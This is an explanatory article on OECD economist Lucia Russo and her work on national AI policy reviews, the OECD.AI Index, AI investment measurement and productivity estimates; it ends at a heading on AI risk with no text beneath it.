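# Lucia Russo: economist and AI policy analyst at the OECD

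## Who is Lucia Russo, and how did she come to work on AI at the OECD?

Lucia Russo is an economist and policy analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 38 member countries that produces analysis, statistics and policy standards. She works in its artificial intelligence (AI) division, where she studies governments' AI strategies and rules and how countries' efforts compare.

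Russo's work is of interest mainly because it builds on the OECD AI Principles, which the organisation adopted in 2019 and nearly fifty governments now support. She is one of the officials who turn the Principles into reports, measures and guidance that ministries can use. These officials have little public profile, but they write a good deal of what governments read about AI. Most of it appears under the OECD's name, so it takes some care to establish which texts are hers.

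### Education and earlier career

Russo holds a bachelor's degree in economics and a master's in development economics, both from Roma Tre University. Before joining the OECD, she was an economist at the European Commission, in the Digital Economy and Skills Unit of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. According to her OECD staff profile, *Lucia Russo*, she designed digital skills policies there and led work on evaluating EU digital research programmes.

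That unit did a lot of measurement. Lucilla Sioli, a former head, was responsible for publishing the Digital Economy and Society Index, according to her European Forum Alpbach biography. The index compared EU countries using a composite score, a single number that combines several rescaled and weighted indicators. A later head, Fabrizia Benini, worked on measuring the digital economy and on policy for the digital skills gap, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Fabrizia Benini*. Russo's work at the OECD has a similar mix of policy analysis and country comparison. Neither of her own biographies mentions the index, and she may not have worked on it, so the similarity doesn't establish that her earlier job led to her OECD work.

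Neither her staff profile nor the World Policy Conference's biography, *Lucia Russo*, gives a year for her degrees, her time at the Commission or her arrival at the OECD, and neither lists any research from before she joined.

Russo may also have a third degree. Her staff profile describes her as "currently pursuing" AI4GOV, a master's in artificial intelligence for public services. The polytechnics of Madrid and Milan run it with Friedrich-Alexander-Universität and Tallinn University of Technology, according to Politecnico di Milano's *AI4Gov Open Event* (2024). But the profile dates from before AI had its own division at the OECD. It places her in the AI unit of the Digital Economy Policy Division, where an undated event biography, the OECD's *Karine Perset*, also places the unit, with Perset as its head. The World Policy Conference biography uses the new division's name and doesn't mention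 the master's. She may since have finished it or dropped it.

### The Secretariat, the Principles and GPAI

Russo belongs to the OECD Secretariat, the permanent staff who gather evidence and draft reports for committees of member-government representatives to discuss. The governments, not the staff, decide the organisation's standards by consensus. A staff economist has influence earlier, when she chooses what to compare and how to describe what she finds.

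The AI Principles are formally an OECD Recommendation. A Recommendation does not bind anyone in law, but a government that adheres to it makes a political commitment to follow it. The text has two halves. The first sets out five values for everyone who builds or runs AI systems, and Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, lists them as the 2024 revision left them:

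- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with fairness and privacy among them
- transparency and explainability (people should be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI system and, where it matters, why it produced a given result)
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The second half recommends that governments invest in AI research and development, help build the data, computing and other foundations that AI needs, create a policy environment in which trustworthy AI can spread, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate with other countries.

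These requests are broad. A government can promise to invest in research without committing to a sum or a date, and two countries can both adhere in good faith while running very different programmes. Most of the follow-up work comes from this breadth. By 2025, 48 countries and the European Union had adhered, including Egypt and eight Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to a session description for the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on internet policy. Many of them want to know what adherence should look like in practice.

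Russo gave her own account of this at a panel in December 2024, which the World Policy Conference (2024) transcribed. She called the Principles the first intergovernmental standards on AI, and said the OECD's task since then had been to show policymakers "how to move from these principles to practice". She mentioned a network of outside experts, which she valued for mixing disciplines and interest groups, and the organisation's AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, a website with data on AI and a database of national policies. As an example of its data, she said the share of venture capital going to generative AI start-ups had risen from 1% to 18% since 2022. The site also hosts a blog, the AI Wonk, where staff and outside experts write under their own names.

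The audience for this work widened in July 2024, when the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) joined forces with the OECD. GPAI was a separate group of governments, launched in 2020, with an overlapping membership and a similar purpose. The merger plan, which the OECD posted on *The AI Wonk* page in December 2024, cites lower costs and less duplication as reasons. It keeps the GPAI name and puts all member countries on an equal footing, whether or not they belong to the OECD. New countries can join if all existing members agree. OECD staff serve as the secretariat, under the OECD's rules of procedure. The Internet Governance Forum counted 44 countries and nearly 600 experts in the combined communities for 2025.

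### How a report gets written, and who gets the credit

The two bodies of government delegates that matter most for Russo's reports are the Digital Policy Committee and the Working Party on AI Governance. Usually, staff draft a report on a subject in the committee's programme of work, delegates comment on it, often at more than one meeting, and staff revise it. The committee then approves the text and "declassifies" it, the OECD's term for releasing a document to the public, and the Secretariat prepares it for publication.

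OECD publications are official, but they don't represent any government's position. Under the standard notice, which appears in the OECD's *Gender Equality in Changing World* (2025), the Secretary-General is responsible for the publication, and its arguments do not necessarily reflect the views of member countries. Some reports are produced differently. In 2024, the G7 governments asked the OECD for a way to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Secretariat ran a pilot and wrote up the results, G7 ministers discussed them in October, and the Italian government prepared the report for publication. A disclaimer on OECD.AI states that blog posts express their authors' opinions.

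Individual names, where they appear at all, tend to be in the acknowledgements, which can also include people who were not authors. *Digital Transitions for Gender Equality* (Feikova, Michalak and colleagues, 2024) credits each section to its authors and then thanks a long list of other staff. Karine Perset is on the second list, so it would be a mistake to call her an author of the report.

Three phrases recur in such notes. The OECD uses them in more or less their ordinary office sense:

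| Wording | What it normally means | How far it supports a claim of authorship |
|---|---|---|
| "Led by" | The person planned the work, coordinated contributors and usually wrote a good part of the text | Strong, though rarely sole authorship |
| "Prepared by" | The person drafted the text, alone or with others | Strong, but with no indication of who wrote which part |
| "Under the strategic direction of" | A manager set the aims and reviewed the result | Weak: this is oversight, and the manager may have written nothing |

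Russo may not be the only person to have led the OECD's work on measuring AI. Her World Policy Conference biography says that she leads the development of a "composite measurement framework for AI". Julia Schmidt, an economist who has since left the OECD for a doctorate, writes that she herself led a team to design and implement the OECD AI Index, which appears to be the same line of work. Neither statement means that one person created the index, and both can be true, since a project that lasts several years can have different leaders for its design and its data, or a new leader after a change of staff.

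### Her post and her colleagues

Russo works in the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies division of the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. She analyses national AI strategies, policies and regulation, and coordinates the AI country reviews, in which staff examine one government's policies in depth. She also presents the division's work in public. In 2025 she helped organise an Internet Governance Forum session on a toolkit for putting the Principles into practice, and was its designated online moderator. She also spoke at the session, though Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* mistakenly lists her as "Lucia Rossi".

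Sara Rendtorff-Smith has headed the division since January 2026, according to the OECD's *Sara Rendtorff-Smith*. Before that, she advised on technology, peace and security at Denmark's mission to the United Nations, and she had earlier worked on AI policy at MIT.

Karine Perset, the manager most often named alongside Russo, is now the deputy head. She ran the AI unit when it was still part of the digital economy division. In 2025 she was acting head of the new division, and many web pages still give her that title. According to her current OECD profile, she oversees OECD.AI, GPAI and the expert network. Earlier, she advised the committee through which governments take part in ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

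Luis Aranda is a policy analyst with a doctorate in economics who joined the OECD from Microsoft in 2017. The OECD's *Luis Aranda* also lists him in the expert group on AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system leads to harm. Noah Oder, whom the OECD describes as a consultant to its AI team, trained in political science and European studies. His blog posts cover similar topics to Russo's country work, including an October 2023 post on how countries were applying the Principles four years on and a June 2024 post on Germany. Jeff Mollins is another of Russo's colleagues working on AI at the OECD.

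Others in the division do similar work. Sara Marchi, a consultant, also analyses national AI strategies and regulatory approaches, according to the OECD's *Sara Marchi*. Clémence Descubes, who came from the European Central Bank, works on AI policy and measurement, according to the OECD's *Clemence Descubes*. Country analysis is evidently done by a team, which is another reason to check the byline before crediting any of it to Russo.

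### A post on the gender gap

*Artificially Inequitable?*, a blog post that OECD.AI published for International Women's Day in March 2023, may be joint work by Russo, Aranda and Celine Caira, an economist in the same team, but no confirmed byline supports that. The OECD's follow-up a year later, *Deliberate, inclusive AI policies to empower women in Africa* (2024), attributes the question raised in the first post to "the OECD.AI team", and Caira's OECD profile, *Celine Caira*, does not list the post. It therefore cannot count as Russo's work, or as evidence that she and Aranda wrote together.

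The post, whoever wrote it, is typical of the team's method of collecting several imperfect indicators and drawing a modest policy conclusion. The OECD's *Artificially Inequitable?* reports that only one in four researchers publishing on AI in 2022 was a woman. Women contributed to about 45% of AI publications worldwide, while almost 90% had at least one male author. Men working alone or in all-male teams wrote 55%, and women working without men wrote 11%. On LinkedIn, men were twice as likely as women to report AI skills, though the number of women with such skills was growing faster.

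These numbers are imperfect because the publication data rely on software that guesses gender from names, keeping only guesses with a probability of at least 85%, and because LinkedIn's coverage varies a lot from country to country. The general picture has still held up. In a webinar described in the OECD's *Ensuring equitable AI* (2025), Caira said women made up less than 30% of the world's AI talent as of 2023.

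The post argues that new AI models have not changed the remedy much, and that governments should return to basic measures: teaching women digital skills, supporting them in AI research and in bringing products to market, and keeping stereotypes out of AI systems. Its examples are a Canadian training programme for women in science and engineering, an American effort to bring under-represented researchers into health AI, and a Dutch guide to preventing discrimination by algorithms.

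## What has she reported about how governments carry out AI policy?

Most of what the OECD knows about national AI policies comes from governments. Twice a year it asks officials in about 70 jurisdictions to fill in a structured survey on their AI programmes, including budgets and target groups (OECD, 2024). The answers go into the OECD.AI database. Russo's country work draws on this material, but the projects she has led also use interviews, outside data and, in the European Union, a separate survey.

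### The Principles after four years

In October 2023 the OECD published *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, which takes stock of the policies governments had reported by that May. Noah Oder's blog post about it followed on 31 October. Russo probably worked on both, since she and Oder wrote much of the OECD's review of Germany together soon afterwards. But Oder's OECD author page lists no co-authors and the OECD's abstract of the report names no one, so neither text is firm evidence of her views.

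In 2017 only Canada, Finland and Japan had a national AI strategy, and by 2023 the OECD had catalogued more than 50, according to ComplexDiscovery's *OECD Finds Countries Making Progress Implementing AI Principles, But Challenges Remain*, a trade-press summary. Its database kept growing after the report and by January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the EU and the 46 countries that had then adhered to the Principles. Of those 46 countries, 41 had a national strategy and three were writing one.

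The OECD also sorted governments' approaches to regulation, mainly into ethics frameworks, AI-specific laws and regulatory sandboxes. An ethics framework sets out principles such as fairness and accountability, usually without legal force. Japan had one and gave organisations specific guidelines for applying it. AI-specific laws are legally binding, and Canada had proposed one that would require transparency and risk management for sensitive systems. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. According to the OECD's later review, Germany planned a federal law on sandboxes.

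Much of this has since changed. The Canadian bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The EU, which also had only a proposal in 2023, adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, days after the report came out, and revised its AI Principles more broadly in May 2024, both partly because of generative AI.

A more basic problem with the counts is that they don't show whether the initiatives work. In the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Susan Aaronson examined everything that governments had listed in the database by August 2022. According to the *Executive Summary*, there were 814 entries, and governments had marked 48 of them as evaluated. Aaronson could find an evaluation for only four. Of the others, 27 had no link to one, eight linked to ordinary reports, and three led to error pages.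 She also found entries that did not match what governments had put on their own websites.

OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to judge them, and that they did encourage countries to evaluate. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had begun decades ago. Ministries may hold evaluations that she couldn't find, so her count of four is a minimum. But the OECD took a similar view in April 2024, when it told its Council that mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating AI strategies were "still rare".

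### The review of Germany

A country review can go further because staff don't have to rely on the government's own account of the results. Three German ministries share responsibility for the national AI strategy, which dates from 2018. They updated it in 2020, and the government later announced that it would increase the strategy's budget from EUR 3 billion to EUR 5 billion. In 2023–24 the ministries evaluated the strategy and invited the OECD to compare Germany with other countries. The labour ministry helped pay for the work.

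Russo led the team, with support from Oder and guidance from Karine Perset, according to the OECD's acknowledgements. She was also a lead author of five of the nine chapters that follow the summary of findings. The team combined data from OECD.AI, research from an OECD programme on AI and work funded by the German government, and interviews with a wide range of people in Germany, according to the abstract.

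They found a country that was much better at AI research than at using AI. German researchers ranked among the world's most productive, and the country had plenty of supercomputers when most of Europe was short of computing power. But companies were slow to take AI up, and manufacturing, on which the German economy depends, was slower than other sectors. The OECD blamed several things:

- too little venture capital, and a general wariness of innovation after a decade of growth
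- a shortage of people with AI skills, whose size nobody had measured properly
- government data that mostly remained closed, and patchy internet connections in rural areas
- ministries that each ran their own AI projects under their own rules, with the federal states moving at different speeds

The team recommended focusing the strategy on the sectors where AI was likely to matter most, widening access to data, involving citizens and workers more, and securing commitment from the top of government. Separate bodies ran policy on AI, data and digital infrastructure, and none had the authority to coordinate the others, so the OECD suggested that the Federal Chancellery do it.

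The ministries that had asked for the review can't have entirely welcomed that, so German funding doesn't seem to have made the review flattering. The method also avoids some of the problems of self-reporting, since anyone can count publications and supercomputers without asking a ministry. It is weaker at showing cause and effect. The Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer institutes were strong long before 2018, so Germany's research ranking is poor evidence that the AI strategy worked.

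### The EU Coordinated Plan on AI

Russo later led a similar exercise for all 27 EU member states. The Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence is a joint commitment by the European Commission and the member states, which launched it in 2018 and revised it in 2021. Under its four parts, governments are supposed to create the right conditions for AI by coordinating their policies, opening up data and building computing capacity; fund research and help firms bring the results to market; teach people AI skills and attract talent; and encourage the use of AI in sectors such as health, farming and transport. The plan also sets an EU-wide target of at least EUR 20 billion a year in public and private AI investment by 2030, which the OECD examined in a separate report.

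DG CONNECT, the European Commission department where Russo used to work, arranged through a contribution agreement for the OECD to check progress on the EU's coordinated AI plan. The first volume of the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, covers what governments have done. The second, published in February 2026, covers how much farms, hospitals, factories and transport companies use AI.

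Russo led the team for both OECD volumes, according to their acknowledgements, and Perset provided "strategic direction and editing", so Perset worked on the text as well as supervising it. Two health specialists wrote the first volume's section on health. Commission staff were closely involved throughout, and the reviewers included Lucilla Sioli, a former head of Russo's old unit who had become director of the EU AI Office. This gave the team good access, but the volumes are not an outsider's audit, because the Commission is jointly responsible for the plan.

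#### What governments have done

For the first volume, the team did desk research, then ran an online survey between July and October 2024, which all 27 governments answered. Officials from 23 of them also joined group interviews, where the team asked about gaps and inconsistencies in the answers. Staff then wrote a note on each country and asked its authorities to confirm it, except for Estonia, whose survey response contained too little for a full note. The figures below come from the OECD's overview and mostly describe the situation in December 2024.

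| What governments reported | Member states, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| A national AI strategy | 24 |
| A dedicated budget for that strategy | 12 |
| A national data strategy | 15 |
| Initiatives that use AI for environmental goals | 15 |
| Measures to reduce AI's own environmental footprint | 7 |
| Initiatives on AI in transport | 17 |
| Initiatives on sharing transport data | 3 |

Nearly every government had a strategy, but fewer than half had set aside money for it. The others paid for AI through individual ministries or general digital budgets, which makes the spending very hard to trace. EU programmes are little help because they don't tag AI spending separately. The rest of the table shows a similar gap, with governments quick to announce uses for AI but much slower to deal with less attractive matters such as data sharing and energy use.

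According to the OECD's summary, about a quarter of member states had programmes to attract or keep AI researchers and postgraduates, but only one reported helping employers outside universities recruit AI professionals. Many officials valued the plan's overall goals but told the OECD they needed more practical guidance on how to meet them.

The findings on evaluation are close to Aaronson's. More than half of the governments said they had evaluated their national strategies, but relatively few had published the results. Although Russo's team had checked governments' answers more thoroughly than the database does, governments were still the main source, and some gave much more detail than others. The OECD therefore recommended common EU indicators, which would at least let outsiders compare countries on the same terms.

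#### Who uses AI

The second volume looks instead at organisations, because more of them should be using AI well if AI policies are working. The team chose three uses of AI in each of four sectors. In farming, these were robots, predictive analytics, and the monitoring of crops, soil and livestock. Between December 2024 and May 2025, staff read the literature, interviewed practitioners and attended Commission workshops on three of the sectors.

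In 2024 the AI adoption rate was 8% in transport and 11% in manufacturing, compared with an average of 13% across the EU economy, according to the OECD's summary. The OECD had no comparable figures for health or farming, but anecdotal evidence suggested that use was limited there too. Many organisations that used AI were running pilots or using it for a narrow task such as text mining. These figures are now two years old, a long time in AI, and are best read as a starting point. The European Commission has used them as a baseline for workshops under its Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI across the economy.

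Farming is a good example of why uptake is slow. Agricultural employment fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2008 and 2023, and only 6.5% of the workforce is under 35. Robots that weed, spray or milk could make up for some of the missing labour, but they are expensive, they don't always work with a farm's other equipment, and many rural areas lack the broadband the robots need. The buyers are mostly large farms and growers of high-value crops. The OECD recommended public datasets on soil, weather and crop performance, better rural connections, training built around demonstrations, and regulatory guidance written for agriculture.

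The barriers were much the same in all four sectors, and small firms had the most difficulty. Organisations couldn't find enough people who understood both AI and the sector, good data were scarce, upfront costs were high, and firms had trouble working out how the AI Act fitted with data protection and sector-specific rules.

The interviews are the weakest part of the evidence. Only 45 of the about 250 people the team approached agreed to talk, and none were from car manufacturers. The OECD acknowledges that those who volunteered may be unusually well informed or engaged. Some also came from companies that develop or sell AI, which have a reason to be optimistic about it. More importantly, neither volume can establish whether a particular policy raised adoption, because that would require comparing firms that received support with similar firms that did not.

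### A toolkit for governments with less capacity

Germany could invite an OECD team to examine its AI strategy, and the European Commission could arrange this for EU governments. Many other countries that have signed up to the OECD AI Principles have few specialists and little money for this sort of work. Costa Rica therefore proposed the online toolkit that Russo presented at the Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025.

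According to the captions of IGF's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI An OECD Toolkit* (2025), Marlon Avalos, a director in Costa Rica's science ministry, said that many countries, especially in the Global South, still lacked the tools and institutions to act on the Principles. Costa Rica had launched its own AI strategy the previous October and had found it hard to choose between its many priorities.

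Russo described a toolkit with two parts. In the first, a government would assess its own AI governance to identify which areas it needed to strengthen and which to tackle first. It would then get suggestions based on what comparable countries with similar problems had done. The second part would build on the OECD.AI database of national policies, with further examples from countries and regions. She put some emphasis on designing the toolkit with its future users, through regional workshops where officials could explain what they found difficult and what had helped.

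The OECD launched the first version of its AI Policy Toolkit in 2026, under the Global Partnership on AI. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, the OECD had held workshops in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, and contributors to the toolkit included Costa Rica, Japan, South Korea, Italy, France, the United Kingdom and the EU. Digital Watch credits organisations, not individuals, so it is unclear how much of the finished toolkit is Russo's work.

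Suppose an official in a small agriculture ministry has to write a plan for AI in farming, with no AI specialist and poor broadband outside the capital. In the design that Russo described, the official would start with the self-assessment, which would probably direct her to work on internet connections and farm data well before robots. (Digital Watch says the launched version helps governments to identify priorities, but doesn't mention a self-assessment, so this step may have changed.) She would then search the site for examples. Its semantic search matches the meaning of a query and not just its words, so "AI for small farms with bad internet" could turn up a scheme for giving growers advice by text message. The guidance is not prescriptive, so she could compare several such schemes, preferably from countries with similar budgets, and choose one to adapt.

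Anne Rachel Inné, who heads Niger's information society agency, told the same forum that real cases would be more useful to African governments than generic benchmarks, because benchmarks don't show how to make something work in a particular country. She also asked for guidance in modules, so that countries could pick what they needed. The toolkit seems to suit both requests. But if its examples come largely from the OECD.AI database, many will be policies that nobody has publicly evaluated, and an official would be wise to call the ministry that ran a scheme before copying it.

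## How has she measured national progress on AI, and what economic gains does she expect?

Country reviews take many interviews and quickly go out of date, so the OECD needed less laborious measures to compare dozens of governments every year. Russo has worked on two, an index of how far countries have put the AI Principles into practice and an estimate of how much EU countries invest in AI. The results of both depend heavily on choices the staff had to make, often without much data to guide them.

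### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index gives each country a composite score. The OECD (2026) released the technical paper explaining it on 19 February 2026. In the acknowledgements, the OECD credits its Secretariat with preparing the paper and names Russo first and Jeff Mollins second. She also leads the work, according to her biography, so she was very likely one of the main people behind the Index.

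The paper builds on the work of an expert group that met eight times over two years, with members from Stanford, Georgetown University and the European Commission's research centre, among others. Soumitra Dutta, dean of Oxford's business school, co-chaired it with Yoav Evenstein, who runs the company Axitrack.AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the project financially. The OECD says its staff presented the method and results to the Working Party on AI Governance five times. Governments therefore had several chances to comment on a method that would be used to score them. This gives the Index more official backing than a university's index would have, but delegates have an obvious interest in indicators on which their own countries do well.

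The OECD originally aimed to cover all ten Principles and as many countries as possible in time for the 2024 review of the Principles, according to an earlier description of the project on its *AI Index* page. The published Index came out almost two years after that review. It covers only OECD member countries and only the five recommendations to governments, not the five values, such as fairness and transparency. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the AI systems people use in a country are fair or safe. Egypt and other adherents outside the OECD have no score yet, though they may need the comparison most. The OECD plans to add them as data become available.

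### From indicators to a score

The OECD built the Index with one component for each of its five recommendations to governments. Each component is divided into sub-components, which have one or more indicators each. Some of the 28 indicators are new and others were already on OECD.AI. The OECD says the site's data pages draw on OpenAlex for research papers, GitHub for software projects, Preqin for investment, Studyportals for university courses and LinkedIn for jobs and skills, though the Index may not use all of these. Research papers suit the component on research and development, and software projects or investment suit the one on the wider AI ecosystem. The OECD's database of national policies suits the component on governance, and courses and skills suit the one on preparing workers. International cooperation is the hardest to measure, because counting the agreements a country has joined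 would not show how much it has done to carry them out.

Staff then put the data into comparable form, fill in missing values, rescale the indicators, weight them and add everything up. Rescaling is necessary because nobody can sensibly add a number of research papers to a percentage of workers. The most common formulas for an index like this, though not necessarily the exact ones the OECD uses, are:

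*Rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)*

*Score = (weight 1 × rescaled value 1) + (weight 2 × rescaled value 2) + …*

The weights add up to 1. Here is a small example with three countries and two indicators, in which all the figures are invented:

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers per million people | 500 | 300 | 100 |
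| Papers, rescaled | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Workers with AI skills | 1.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Skills, rescaled | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Score with equal weights | 65 | 75 | 0 |
| Score with 70% of the weight on papers | 79 | 65 | 0 |

Country B leads if the two indicators count equally, and Country A leads if papers count for more. Nothing about the countries has changed.

Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose Country B had never published its skills figure, and staff filled the gap with the average of the other two countries' figures, 1.3%. Country A would then have the highest value, so its rescaled skills score would jump from 30 to 100, while B's would fall to 50. With equal weights, A's overall score would rise by 35 points to 100, compared with 50 for B.

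### What the results can support

The OECD calculated the Index for 2023 and 2024 and found large differences between countries and between components, according to a Ukrainian summary, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026). The differences between components are a good reason to look past the overall score. Germany, with its strong research and slow adoption, could easily come out as average overall, and its ministries would learn very little from that score. Comparing the two years is also risky. The OECD warns that indicators and data may change between editions, so a country's score can rise without any improvement in its policies.

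Critics of composite indices usually object that the people who build them can change the order of countries by choosing different weights or indicators, as in the invented example. Statisticians have long argued about this. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which presents Stanford's own index of national AI activity, cites a review of the field in which weighting and aggregation draw substantial criticism.

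The OECD responded with robustness and sensitivity checks, in which staff recalculate the scores under different assumptions to see how much they change. These checks partly address the objection because they can reveal which countries' positions depend on a particular set of weights. They do much less to address the choice of indicators, since recalculating scores from the same 28 can't show what those indicators leave out. Russo's EU review showed that many governments have an AI strategy with no budget of its own. If an index counted strategies, these governments would score well under almost any weights, and a government could raise its score just by publishing a strategy.

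The OECD also says that the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and doesn't measure implementation in absolute terms. That's sensible, but many readers will rank the countries anyway, because each one has a score.

### Why AI investment is hard to see

The investment estimates show more clearly how much such choices matter, because Russo and her co-authors published every country's figures under two sets of assumptions. François Fonteneau, the first author, works in the OECD's statistics directorate. Two of the seven authors came from the EU AI Office, and the EU helped fund the work.

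Governments and companies often announce large sums for AI, but some of these are actual spending, some are budgets and some are promises spread over many years. National accounts, the official statistics on a country's output and investment, would normally show how much was actually invested. But Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* that the international rules in force for the years they studied dated from 2008 and had no separate entry for AI. A bank that bought a fraud-detection system would have recorded it as software. The United Nations adopted new rules that list AI in March 2025, and the first national estimates under them should arrive by 2029 or 2030.

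The authors worked around this in two steps. They took a country's total spending on something that AI needs, such as software, and multiplied it by an estimate of AI's share. In Germany, for example, they estimated that 24.3% of information and communication technology (ICT) specialists worked on AI. Total pay for ICT specialists there was about EUR 128 billion, so they counted EUR 31.1 billion as AI investment. They did the same for ten items in all:

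| Item | How the authors set AI's share | AI investment in the EU, 2023 (EUR billion) |
|---|---|---|
| ICT specialists' pay | AI specialists as a share of ICT specialists | 101.3 |
| Software and databases | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 67.0 |
| Research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and of publications | 33.4 |
| Organisational capital, brands and design | AI's share of all patents | 22.9 |
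| Computer hardware | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 15.3 |
| Telecommunications equipment | AI patents relative to ICT patents | 13.1 |
| Corporate training | AI's share of all patents | 3.7 |
| University teachers' pay | AI programmes as a share of all programmes | 0.3 |

The total was EUR 257 billion, 73% of it from private organisations. Germany, France and the Netherlands invested the most, and Ireland invested the most per person. The authors also compared investment in research, software and equipment, which was EUR 129 billion in the EU and about EUR 314 billion in the United States. That comparison is less certain because the method relies on patents, and American patent rules differ from European ones.

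### How far to trust the EUR 257 billion

Fonteneau and colleagues give a range of EUR 220 billion to EUR 294 billion, which they calculated by raising and lowering AI's shares according to how much those shares varied between countries. This is reasonable when there is no better method, but variation between countries is not the same as error. If patents overstate AI's share of software spending everywhere, the true figure could lie well outside the range.

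Patents seem to be a poor guide to AI investment, especially in small countries. Lithuania had more AI patents than ICT patents, which is possible because the OECD identifies the two groups separately. Its AI share was therefore 133%, and its AI software investment was estimated at EUR 1.7 billion, more than the roughly EUR 1.3 billion the country spent on all software. Romania had no AI patents in the data, so its estimated spending on AI software and hardware was zero, even though the figures also implied that more than half of its ICT specialists worked on AI.

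The largest item also has problems. The authors had no direct count of AI specialists in each country, so they used the number of university places on programmes with AI content instead. They then counted all of these specialists' pay as investment, whereas national accountants normally count only the time programmers spend creating software that lasts. The authors argue that AI is still immature, so even its everyday use builds skills. That may be partly true, but counting all the pay makes the total much larger.

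As a check, the authors recalculated everything with less reliance on patents. For software and equipment, they averaged the patent ratio with the share of AI specialists. The EU total fell by only 6%, to EUR 242 billion, but some countries' figures changed a lot:

| Country | Original estimate (EUR billion) | Alternative estimate (EUR billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| France | 44.1 | 36.7 |
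| Netherlands | 24.3 | 19.5 |
| Italy | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| Greece | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Romania | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Germany and France remain the top two, but Italy overtakes the Netherlands for third place and Romania overtakes Greece. The usual objection to composite indices therefore applies here to countries with close scores, and matters less for the leaders. The OECD.AI Index uses different data and many more indicators, so it may not behave the same way, but this check is a good reason not to make much of small gaps in that Index either.

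The total is harder to defend when compared with the EU's target of EUR 20 billion a year by 2030. In *What gets measured gets managed*, a signed OECD blog post, Russo, Sara Marchi, Mollins and Antoine-Alexandre André wrote that the EU had "largely met" this target in 2023. By their measure, it had exceeded the target almost thirteen times over. They also estimated that investment in data and equipment alone was already about EUR 20 billion in 2015, three years before the EU launched its plan. Since this would mean that countries had met the target before it was set, the target must have used a different definition of investment.

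An earlier estimate by AI Watch, a European Commission project, put the EU's AI investment in 2020 at between EUR 12.7 billion and EUR 16 billion, up 20–28% from the year before. Even at 28% a year, EUR 16 billion would have grown to only about EUR 34 billion by 2023. Most of the gap between that and the later estimate of EUR 257 billion must come from differences in what the two teams counted and how they set AI's share, rather than from rapid growth in investment.

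Russo and her co-authors wrote in the post that "we finally have the tools to start managing AI investment". This seems too confident for a method that the OECD calls experimental on its *Measuring AI investment* page. But they did publish their assumptions and country tables in enough detail for other people to find the problems. Few who announce AI spending do as much, and the sums are growing. In February 2025 the EU announced a target of EUR 200 billion for AI investment, and in *From frameworks to factories* (2026), Open Future asks whether anyone can verify such claims.

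### The gains she expects

Russo gave her clearest account of AI's economic benefits in a short talk at the World Policy Conference in December 2024, citing only other people's estimates. According to the conference transcript, she said forecasts of AI's contribution to annual labour productivity growth ranged from about 0.1 percentage points, in a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 1.5 points. Her colleagues in the OECD's Economics Department had estimated 0.5 to 0.9 points.

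These gains compound each year. After ten years, an extra 0.1 points a year would make workers about 1% more productive than they would otherwise have been, compared with 5% to 9% for the OECD range and 16% for an extra 1.5 points a year. Russo concluded that AI could raise productivity growth but would not bring back the rates of the 1960s. She added that the estimates depended on how capable AI systems became, how well they worked with technologies such as robotics, whether labour and capital moved to where they were useful and, perhaps most of all, how many organisations adopted AI. AI systems have become much more capable since 2024, which is a good reason to treat that year's figures as dated.

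She had three suggestions for governments. They should build trust in AI without hampering innovation, because people won't want systems they don't believe are transparent, accountable and safe. They should support adoption by investing in what AI needs to be useful, such as digital infrastructure and above all skills. And they should help workers change jobs and make sure that financial systems move capital to growing firms. The emphasis on skills is consistent with the shortages described in her EU review.

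Russo also named three concerns. She said generative AI had sped up the production and spread of disinformation, an old problem. Developers had trained their models on a great deal of copyrighted material, which raised the question of fair pay for authors. The third concern was jobs, though she noted that the disruption people feared had not yet happened.

### What the OECD has found since

The OECD has since extended its productivity estimates to the G7 group of large advanced economies. Over a ten-year horizon, it expects AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, where finance, ICT and other services highly exposed to AI are large and adoption is more widespread. It expects gains up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries. The top of the range is higher than the 0.9 points that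 Russo cited. The differences between countries are in line with her emphasis on adoption but don't confirm it, because the pace of adoption is one of the model's assumptions.

*The employment impact of AI*, an OECD brief published in December 2026, provides some direct evidence on jobs from a survey of employers and workers in 14 countries. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in reducing their headcount, and most did not expect it to lead to cuts in the near future. So Russo's remark that the disruption had not materialised still broadly holds two years later. The risk of job loss seems larger for people early in their careers, low-skilled workers and employees of large firms. Many workers remain worried about their jobs, and they may have reason to be, since near-term expectations are not much of a guide to what employers will do once AI can handle more of the work.

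## What has she said about AI risk, and what is her part in the OECD's work on it?

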